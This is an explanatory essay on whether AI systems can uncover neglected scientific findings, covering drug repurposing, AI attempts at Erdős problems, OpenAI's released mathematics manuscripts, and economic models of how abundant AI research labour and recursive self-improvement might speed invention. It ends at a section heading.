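Software can compare every known drug with every known disease, which no doctor has time to do. The charity Every Cure's software scores about 75 million pairs using published research and medical data. By the end of 2025, its staff had assessed about 8,000 of them. Doctors then reviewed 99 closely and 16 in depth, the charity's scientific advisers endorsed 11, and 9 became active programmes. Every Cure's co-founder, the doctor David Fajgenbaum, had earlier found a treatment for his own rare disease by studying his blood samples. The drug was sirolimus, another name for the rapamycin used in the ageing trial.

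These programmes are mostly still ideas, and the best evidence for some of them is older than the platform. One involves injecting the local anaesthetic lidocaine around a breast tumour just before surgery. Indian surgeons tested this in a trial of about 1,600 women. Five years later, 90.1% of those who had received the injection were alive, compared with 86.4% of the others. If other hospitals can repeat that result, lidocaine would be a striking example of a neglected treatment, because it is very cheap and operating theatres already stock it. The algorithm contributed little to this finding, though it may help bring it to people's attention.

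TxGNN, which Marinka Žitnik's group at Harvard described in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, learns from a network of known relationships among drugs, genes and diseases. It ranked nearly 8,000 drugs for more than 17,000 diseases. When its developers hid all the known treatments for a disease, it identified them 49% more accurately than the best rival method. Its suggestions also matched drugs that doctors at a large New York hospital system already prescribed off-label. This agreement is encouraging, but doctors can be wrong about which drugs work, as many were about hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19.

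In 2025 Google reported that its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating language models, had suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Human experts helped choose which to test, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes. Many substances that do this later fail in patients because they don't reach the cancer at a safe dose or they harm healthy cells. No trial has tested the co-scientist's suggestions in people with leukaemia.

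Baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, is a rare case with both a prediction and a trial result. In February 2020 researchers at the London company BenevolentAI searched a similar network for drugs that might help against Covid-19 and published their choice in *The Lancet*. In the RECOVERY trial, reported two years later, 12% of patients given baricitinib died, against 14% of those given usual care. The researchers made their prediction before anyone had tried the drug on Covid-19 patients, so it didn't depend on hindsight. But it was one of many predictions that people and programs made in early 2020, and most of the others failed.

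Funders have begun to pay for tests of more predictions. Cures Within Reach (2026), an American charity that funds repurposing trials, chose three trials in rare diseases to test AI-generated matches between drugs and diseases. The American government has agreed to give Every Cure up to $76 million for laboratory studies of at least 20 candidates and clinical trials of 10, according to Global Genes. These results will be more informative than any ranking of candidates, provided the failures are published too.

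Programs might also help by identifying trials that would fail. The Danish company BioinvestGPT simulates trials on virtual patients, and in July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials before their results were known. By October it had been right about five of six. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time, so six forecasts are too few to show whether the simulations work. They were also for new drugs backed by large companies, which have far more data than an old drug in a rare disease.

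### Is another trial worth its cost?

Suppose a public funder tests an old, off-patent drug on 20,000 patients with a common and dangerous condition, at $1,000 per patient. The trial costs $20 million. Assume that:

- the drug has an 8% chance of working, the success rate of the heart disease trials after 2000;
- if it works, it prevents 1.5 deaths per 100 patients, as tranexamic acid did;
- 100,000 patients a year could benefit, and half of them get the drug;
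- the result comes ten years sooner than it otherwise would;
- each death prevented adds 8 years of life, and a year of life is worth $100,000.

A drug that works would prevent 7,500 deaths over the ten years, a benefit worth $6 billion. Multiplying by 8% gives an expected value of $480 million, or 24 times the cost of the trial. The drug's price hardly matters if it is as cheap as tranexamic acid. The table changes one assumption at a time.

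| Assumption changed | Expected value | Cost of trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 million | $20 million |
| 2% chance of success | $120 million | $20 million |
| Result comes only two years sooner | $96 million | $20 million |
| 4,000 patients a year instead of 100,000 | $19 million | $20 million |
| $41,000 per patient, as in company trials | $480 million | $820 million |

Under the starting assumptions, the trial's expected benefits to society exceed its cost if the drug has more than about a 1-in-300 chance of working. This strongly supports the view that cheap opportunities are being missed where a disease is common and often fatal and hospitals can run a simple trial. At company prices, the same trial would cost more than its expected benefits to society. Many apparently neglected trials may therefore need a cheaper way to run them as much as a sponsor.

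The number of worthwhile trials left undone is harder to estimate. Cures Within Reach funded 16% of the requests it received in 2025, but some of those it rejected were probably poor. A computer's 75 million drug-disease pairs don't help with the estimate, because for nearly all of them there is no reason to expect the drug to work. Every Cure advanced about one in 900 of the pairs it assessed, and the assessed pairs had presumably ranked near the top. It aims to advance treatments for 15 to 25 diseases by 2030, which suggests that an organised search would find dozens of good candidates in the next few years, and perhaps hundreds eventually.

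The number of patients also limits how many trials of this size can run, since each needs 20,000, but Britain is some way from that limit. Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* that RECOVERY enrolled only about 15% of the eligible patients in its hospitals. They examined whether two research nurses in each hospital could raise this to 50%, and concluded that the extra staff could be worth paying for because doctors would have learned about dexamethasone sooner.

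Rare diseases need a separate estimate, because there are too few patients for a large trial and a drug must have a big effect to show up in a small one. Suppose a disease affects 400 new patients a year, and an old drug has an 8% chance of giving a quarter of them five more years of life. If a trial brings the result ten years sooner, it is worth $40 million on average. Every Cure's new funding comes to at most $7.6 million per clinical trial, including all the laboratory work. Such a trial would be a good use of public money, but only if the 8% is realistic, and for most rare diseases nobody has run enough trials to know whether it is.

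## What have AI systems found when set on neglected problems?

Mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to test how many low-effort discoveries people have missed. It has long lists of questions that nobody seems to have answered, and researchers can give a whole list to an AI system and count the failures along with the successes. A mathematician can often check a proof in a few days, whereas only a trial can show whether an old drug works in a new disease.

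### Answers already in print

Most of the tests use questions posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website that collects them, and by October 2025 it listed 1,105. Bloom labels a question "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, so some "open" questions may already have been solved.

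That month an OpenAI manager announced that the company's language model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation" because GPT-5 had only found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

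Finding the papers was still useful. Erdős's questions are scattered across many sources, and Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems others had already solved. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, thought at the time that AI was most immediately useful for tedious work such as literature searches, not for solving the hardest open problems.

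### Seven hundred problems in a week

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems then marked open to a research agent built on its Gemini model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, published the figures for every stage, and emphasised them on Tao's advice. A program that checks written arguments first cut the answers to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these:

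- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because the wording allowed a trivial reading.
- 9 gave a correct solution that was already in the literature.
- 4 gave a correct solution that seemed to be new.

The four new solutions amount to 0.6% of the problems, and two of them settled only part of a problem. The team's experts judged that none was substantial enough for a research paper on its own and that some were no harder than student exercises. The most interesting, a solution to Problem 1051, led to a more general result that mathematicians worked out with the AI system.

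Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and other mathematicians found earlier ones. A 1981 paper had answered Problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question in the 2012 selection test for China's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Feng and colleagues think people may have noticed the remaining four solutions too and not considered them worth publishing.

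They concluded that the problems they answered were open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have solved all of them, except perhaps Problem 1051. This largely fits the view that opportunities are being neglected, since known methods were enough and hardly anyone was applying them. But to count as a missed opportunity, a finding must also be worth far more than the effort of finding it, and most of these solutions were worth very little.

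They also took a fair amount of human work. Mathematicians had to judge 200 answers to get four that seemed new, and the slowest step was searching the literature for earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues add that people who claim AI is speeding up science usually count the cases where it helped and leave out the hours spent checking its mistakes.

Better systems have since solved more Erdős problems, but many remain open. Bloom's website had 652 open problems when he went through it for a new test in 2026, though he had been adding problems as well as removing them.

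### Problems that experts had tried

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most evidence of AI solving open problems had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". People announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They often leave out the cost and how much mathematicians helped. The solution may also depend heavily on work in the system's training data.

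Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test that avoids most of these problems. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. Bloom had noticed that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved were ones mathematicians had forgotten until his website revived interest in them, and that the solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques. There were important exceptions, including a famous problem that mathematicians had written many papers about. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a flat surface.

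For the test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received much attention in recent decades. Five AI systems each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The results probably understate their ability, since a system may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean.

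OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four systems solved none. The expected cost of a solution was about $10,000, or roughly five weeks' pay for a researcher who earns $100,000 a year. This figure leaves out the cost of developing the system and the work of choosing the problems, stating them in Lean and understanding the proofs.

Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra try again, often with a larger budget. Over all attempts it solved five.

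| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős first posed Problem 1 in 1931. He asked how small the largest number can be in a set of whole numbers where every selection adds up to a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. For a set of n numbers, repeated doubling makes the largest one half of 2^n, and mathematicians had reduced this fraction to about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed limit above zero. Astra proved that it can come as close to zero as one likes.

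Problem 74 concerns networks that can almost be coloured with two colours so that linked points never match. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network might need infinitely many colours, however close it was to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the network is close enough. The argument is elementary, so a mathematician could presumably have found it decades ago, but anyone who shared Erdős's suspicion would have been looking for an example that doesn't exist.

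Settling Problem 74 cost only $47, but nobody knew beforehand which of the 68 problems would be easy. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution. The total was about eleven times the cost of the first round, for two and a half times as many solutions. If computing is used as a proxy for research effort, this implies a λ of about 0.4, although five solutions are too few for a reliable estimate. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems and solved none. On this set of problems, at least, the easy solutions ran out quickly.

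### Old ideas that nobody had combined

The best candidates for neglected problems in mathematics are ones that people cared about and could have solved by combining published ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an early version of Astra had resolved, or made substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. According to the blogger Willison (2026), OpenAI said that there had been no progress on the main result for each problem for at least a decade, and that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing.

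Scientific American reported that one of the results was less original than it first seemed. Its key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". All the ideas it needed had therefore been in print for about seven years, and mathematicians wanted to solve the problem. This resembles the immune-gene contest, where programmers already knew techniques that biologists needed.

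It is harder to say how cheap the opportunity was. Willison points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each solution cost about $20,000 including the failed attempts, and if one in a hundred did, it cost about $200,000.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results it considered significant into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI also said that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. All of these figures come from OpenAI.

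The success rate would mean less if the model chose some of the problems. Several mathematicians suspected it had, because some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that OpenAI did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem, although an advisory group of mathematicians had recommended releasing such details.

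The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument they all used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof that a computer could check. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious.

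Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a proof in Lean. Some of the others may never be of much use in their present form. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

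Bloom's 68 conjectures test the model better than OpenAI's own selection because he chose them before the release. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them by OpenAI's release. After Astra failed 172 times in a row, one would have expected few further solutions, but twelve more came within weeks. This supports the idea that new tools can refill a stock of cheap discoveries, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the new solutions cost.

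However, an AI system's success on a problem doesn't show that the problem was neglected, because the AI may simply be a better tool. The manuscripts also include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. If these proofs are correct, they show that AI can solve problems that many capable people had failed to solve. Others were already working on a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, when OpenAI claimed in September to have solved it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that the company had used their data and ideas, and about $15 million of computing power. OpenAI denied the allegations.

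### Fields without a list

Most sciences have neither a list like Bloom's nor a quick way to check an answer, so it is harder to tell what AI has contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said its AI model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times. If so, the enzymes were not neglected, and outsiders cannot easily separate what Claude added from what the group had told it.

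AI systems have also found software flaws that people had overlooked for years. Programmers can usually test whether a suspected flaw is real, much as mathematicians can check a proof.

Open-ended research is harder to judge. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished machine-learning work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better on the one question it tried.

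Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the researchers may have been reluctant to accept a rival answer to their own question. But the result fits a limitation that Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge in their test, which measures how well a system solves problems, not how well it finds them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the key statements in his work than to prove them. Outside mathematics, someone usually has to find a neglected question before anyone can work on it.

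### Where scientists point their AI

When scientists choose how to use AI, they don't seem to spread out over neglected questions. A study of 41.3 million papers by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, published in *Nature* in 2026, found that AI slightly narrowed the range of topics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same study, engagement between scientists fell by 22% and work that used AI moved toward the areas richest in data.

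It makes sense that AI draws scientists to popular areas, because those areas have the data it needs. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, has to learn from proteins whose shapes are already known. A scientist can train a program and write a paper within months if others have paid for thousands of measurements. For an obscure gene, somebody must first make the antibodies and chemical probes and run the experiments, and AI does little to reduce those costs. New papers in popular areas also add data, which makes those areas more attractive to the next scientist.

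Language models may strengthen this tendency, because they learn from existing papers, which are scarce on obscure subjects. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study by Song and others, who compared leading models from four companies on chemistry and physics. The correlation between the errors of any two models was above 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Song and others attribute this to the models having learned from much of the same text. A laboratory that asks four models for ideas may therefore get little more variety than if it asked one.

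The narrowing is small so far, and AI may not have caused all of it, because scientists in crowded, data-rich fields had more reason to adopt AI. Other measures are more favourable to AI. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) scored more than a million publications on creativity, defined as a combination of novelty and citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity.

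Both findings can be true, because a paper on a popular topic can still combine ideas in an unusual way. Some of the novelty may also be almost automatic, as when a biologist cites machine-learning papers that few other biologists cite. Ding and colleagues found that scientists who used existing AI tools tended to combine existing knowledge in new ways and were less likely to introduce new terms. They conclude that AI used in this way mostly widens the search through what is already known. Astra did something similar when it combined the papers from 2016 and 2019.

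Funding could push scientists further toward familiar topics. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that proposals written with AI were more likely to win NIH funding but tended to differ less from earlier research. A scientist who wants a grant therefore has little reason to ask an AI system to suggest obscure questions.

The agents that worked through the Erdős problems had no such incentive. Google's agent answered forgotten questions because people gave it every open question on the list, and it had no career that could suffer when it failed on nearly all of them. Publicly funded structural genomics groups similarly aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. A funder could have AI work through the thousands of genes that have never had their own paper, but researchers would still need to check each promising answer in the laboratory.

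## How much would abundant AI research labour speed invention?

The AI systems that worked through Erdős's problems supplied a lot of cheap research labour to mathematics, which needs little else. If the same thing happened across all of science and engineering, the number of researchers would in effect multiply within a few years. If ideas are getting harder to find, we can use the idea production function to forecast how much this would speed up invention. We should then lower the forecast to account for bottlenecks and raise it to account for neglected findings.

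### The basic calculation

Suppose research effort jumps m-fold and stays there, with no duplication (λ = 1). At first, progress runs m times as fast as normal. Research productivity then falls by δ for every year's worth of normal progress, whether researchers take a year or a week to make it. After n years' worth, the pace has therefore dropped to m × e^(−δn), where e is about 2.718. Adding up progress at this falling pace over T years gives:

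years of normal progress = ln(1 + m × δ × T) ÷ δ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and "normal" means the pace just before the jump. For the American economy δ is about 5%. If effort rises 100-fold for ten years, m × δ × T is 50. The logarithm of 51 is 3.93, and dividing by 0.05 gives 79 years of normal progress. At 1.5% a year, that would slightly more than triple TFP.

| Increase in effort (m) | Years of normal progress in a decade, δ = 5% | Same, δ = 2.5% |
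|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 |
| 10-fold | 36 | 50 |
| 100-fold | 79 | 130 |
| 1,000-fold | 124 | 221 |

If research effort stays constant, a decade brings only eight or nine years of normal progress, because effort has to keep growing to sustain the usual pace. Once m is large, each further tenfold increase adds about 46 years of progress to the decade when δ is 5%. Much of the gain comes early, as a 100-fold increase would bring 36 years of progress in the first year and 43 in the next nine.

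The right-hand column shows what happens if half the measured decline in research productivity comes from worsening misallocation, which a new AI workforce might avoid. Half is generous to the neglect picture, since Lehr's estimate of misallocation among companies explains much less.

If λ is 0.75, duplication would reduce the decade's progress only from 79 years' worth to about 67. A 100-fold increase in research labour would count as 32-fold, but duplication would also explain some of the past decline, so δ would be a little under 4%.

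### When research needs more than thought

The calculation treats research effort as a single quantity that AI can multiply. A biology laboratory with 100 times as many scientists and the same number of microscopes would not do 100 times as much research.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, substitution is poor. If labour and experiments count equally and each starts at 1, research effort is:

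effort = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ labour + ½ ÷ experiments)

With 100 times as much labour and no more experiments, effort is 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. Even unlimited labour could only double effort. Using 1.98 instead of 100 in the first formula gives about 14 years of normal progress in a decade. The table shows the results at other elasticities, with labour still up 100-fold and δ at 5%.

| Elasticity between labour and experiments | Increase in research effort | Years of normal progress in a decade |
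|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only input | 100-fold | 79 |
| 2 | 30-fold | 56 |
| 1 | 10-fold | 36 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 14 |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 10 |

This assumption matters more than any other. Halving δ raises the forecast from 79 years to 130 when labour is the only input, but only from 14 to 16 when the elasticity is 0.5. If research needs more experiments as well as more labour, the rate at which ideas get harder to find has little effect on this forecast.

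The number of experiments could also grow. If it too rose tenfold, effort would rise 18-fold and the decade would produce about 46 years of progress. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how quickly people or robots could build and run laboratories.

Jones has done the most to apply this reasoning to AI. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, he and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links". They derive a ceiling on what an economy gains when machines become infinitely good at some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of costs and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of at most:

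(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The doubling above assumes a cost share of one half and an elasticity of 0.5. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so at the same elasticity, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50%, or by only 18% at the elasticity of 0.3 that they prefer.

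They also simulated an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. When they based it on the past record of American business as a whole, growth in income per person rose slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 were only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. When they assumed that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approached 10% a year by 2040, and incomes became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

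These simulations assume that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, which is a big simplification, since a mathematician needs little equipment and a drug trial needs thousands of patients. The elasticity of 0.3 also describes tasks across whole industries. Jones and Tonetti cite Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, but neither figure measures how well thought can replace experiments. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts largely to their views on weak links.

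### What a backlog of neglected findings adds

Suppose neglected findings amount to ten years of normal progress, and AI systems collect them all at the start. If collecting them doesn't make other discoveries harder, a 100-fold increase in effort brings 89 years of progress in a decade instead of 79.

The gain almost disappears if neglected findings are just the easiest part of a single stock of ideas. Researchers with 100 times the usual effort would have reached them within months anyway, and finding them sooner leaves harder problems for the rest of the decade. In the formula, the 1 inside the logarithm becomes e^(δ × 10), or 1.65, and the total is still 79 years.

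With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and experiments, the same backlog raises the total from 14 years to between 19 and 24. A backlog therefore helps most when extra labour adds least, if AI can exploit it without many experiments. Faster software for immune genes would meet that condition, but untested uses of old drugs mostly would not, because testing them requires patients.

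An AI system that can find only the easier discoveries produces a similar one-off gain. In Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, it appears as a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. If h is the share of apples within its reach, the apples left after human effort H and robot effort R are:

apples left = h × e^(−H−R) + (1 − h) × e^(−H)

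The robot cannot reach the share 1 − h, however large R becomes. Suppose it can reach 30% of the remaining improvements to some algorithm, and people find 5% of what remains each year. Finding all of the robot's 30% is equivalent to about seven years of human work. After that, people continue to find 5% of what remains each year. A better robot brings another jump, which fits the way Erdős problems were solved in batches as models improved.

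Cunningham and Shetty guessed that an AI agent in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. A second run would find mostly the same improvements, so running the agent twice would not double the gain, and 1,000 copies of it would not be equivalent to 1,000 researchers. Their model leaves out some of what AI does, since agents also help people work faster and each human discovery may put new improvements within an agent's reach.

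### The case for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the same idea production function as Jones but forecast a much greater acceleration because they expect m to be enormous. When they wrote, growth in computing power and AI efficiency was enough to increase the number of AI systems that companies could run about 25-fold a year. If that growth continued after these systems together matched the world's human researchers, total research effort would grow hundreds of times faster than its past rate of 4% a year.

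They calculate that a century of progress in ten years would need research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, in which AI companies can no longer increase the size of training runs, effort rises 10-million-fold, which they say would bring more than 300 years of progress. Both figures are approximations. Solving their formula exactly gives a required rise of about 2,700-fold for the century, if effort grows at a steady rate, and about 280 years of progress in the conservative scenario. That is still well over a century of progress in a decade, as long as thought is the only input that matters.

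They offer several replies on bottlenecks:

- Progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could race ahead even if medicine stood still.
- Abundant thought would improve the experiments themselves. If microscope time were scarce, it would be worth spending years of AI labour on deciding how to use each hour.
- Simulations could replace some experiments, and robots could eventually run others.
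- AI researchers could train for the equivalent of a million years and combine expertise from many fields.

Their claim about averages conflicts most directly with Jones and Tonetti. The average is the right measure if a century of progress in computer science makes up for none in medicine. But if people mostly want longer lives and better houses, fast progress in mathematics will soon matter less and less to them. The point about better experiments is stronger, since companies and scientists plainly run many wasteful ones, but it implies only a one-off improvement in each kind of experiment.

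MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that their case is less clear if each extra researcher adds less as the tasks that can be done in parallel run out. Under a version of the formula suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, a 10-million-fold increase in research labour raises growth in technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is about a 13-fold speed-up, only slightly more than the tenfold one they need.

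Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* how much each extra unit of intelligence would add to a task when other inputs stay fixed. Experiments take time, some data don't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and human habits slow things down. Amodei thought these limits would restrict progress heavily at first, and less as intelligent systems found ways around them. He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

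Drug research gives a rough idea of what this forecast requires. Its productivity fell about 6.5% a year between 1970 and 2007. At that rate, 50 years of progress in ten would need a 40-fold increase in effective research effort, and 100 years would need about 1,000-fold. The forecast can therefore hold only if Amodei's limits aren't very tight. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed number of experiments, effective research effort could never more than double.

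### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

All these forecasts take m as given, but AI research could itself increase m. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which produce better AI. The number of AI researchers could then rise quickly without more chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep accelerating on its own. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

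return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms

The return to research is λ ÷ β. It is only about a third for the American economy, but the estimate for AI algorithms is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. Efficiency is how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Ability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.

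To keep efficiency tripling every year, research effort also has to triple. A seven-point improvement in AI would supply nearly all of that increase if each point raised research effort by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised it by at most about 9%. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive, after AI had improved by about 16 points since early 2025. They think the staff exaggerated, so the true figure is probably lower.

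By this estimate the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the figure is an average over a period in which each new point seemed to help more than the last. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs Cunningham, he and a co-author call the estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The return to research is uncertain too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing more than threefold a year as a result, while efficiency is growing no faster than threefold, the return is below 1 and each point of ability would have to add more than 15%.

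Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that recent improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that remains true, an automated laboratory could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for the computing power to use them.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get rapidly better at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and easily, such as making software run faster, while improving slowly at everything else. Some of those tasks also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. On their account, AI might soon solve many mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields remained slow.

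Computing power is unlikely to limit the quantity of AI labour for long. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that better chips, more spending and better algorithms combine to increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would increase it 10-billion-fold. The researchers acknowledge that more capable systems may each need far more computing power, and that such growth usually levels off.

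### What AI laboratories have measured

AI companies have already given their own researchers a large amount of AI labour, so their records are the best early evidence of its effect. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the figures in the table.

| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with AI | Anthropic | about 4-fold |
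| Technical workers' own estimates, early 2026 | METR | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Lines of code each engineer adds per day | Anthropic | about 8-fold between 2024 and mid-2026 |
| How often AI made a better research decision than a person | Anthropic | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models |
| Share of research computing spent on coding agents | OpenAI | up 100-fold in six months |
| Speed of experienced programmers in a controlled trial, early 2025 | METR | slower with AI |

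The largest figures come from companies that sell AI, and most of these figures measure activity. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding tool. But a program can have more lines without doing more. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, or that their use is encouraged, but not how much faster research is going.

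METR's trial is the only one in the table that compared people working with and without AI under controlled conditions, but it is also the oldest. AI systems have improved greatly since, so the trial is weak evidence of AI's current effect, though it does show why self-reports need checking.

A more recent METR test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. Two of the main contributors, and an AI model asked separately, estimated that each 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models the improved program and budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. The models made only small contributions. Earlier entrants had probably used up the easy improvements, as the apple-picking model would predict.

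AI has done better on less heavily studied problems. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's report that its AlphaEvolve system made one component of its model training 23% faster. They also describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 of the changes helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he called none of them groundbreaking.

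Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would speed AI research by less than fourfold. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If computing makes up the rest and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, making labour four times as productive raises research effort by only a third, and unlimited labour would raise it by half. But the elasticity in AI research is unknown. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in pay and computing prices, and their results were inconclusive.

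### Could AI slow science down?

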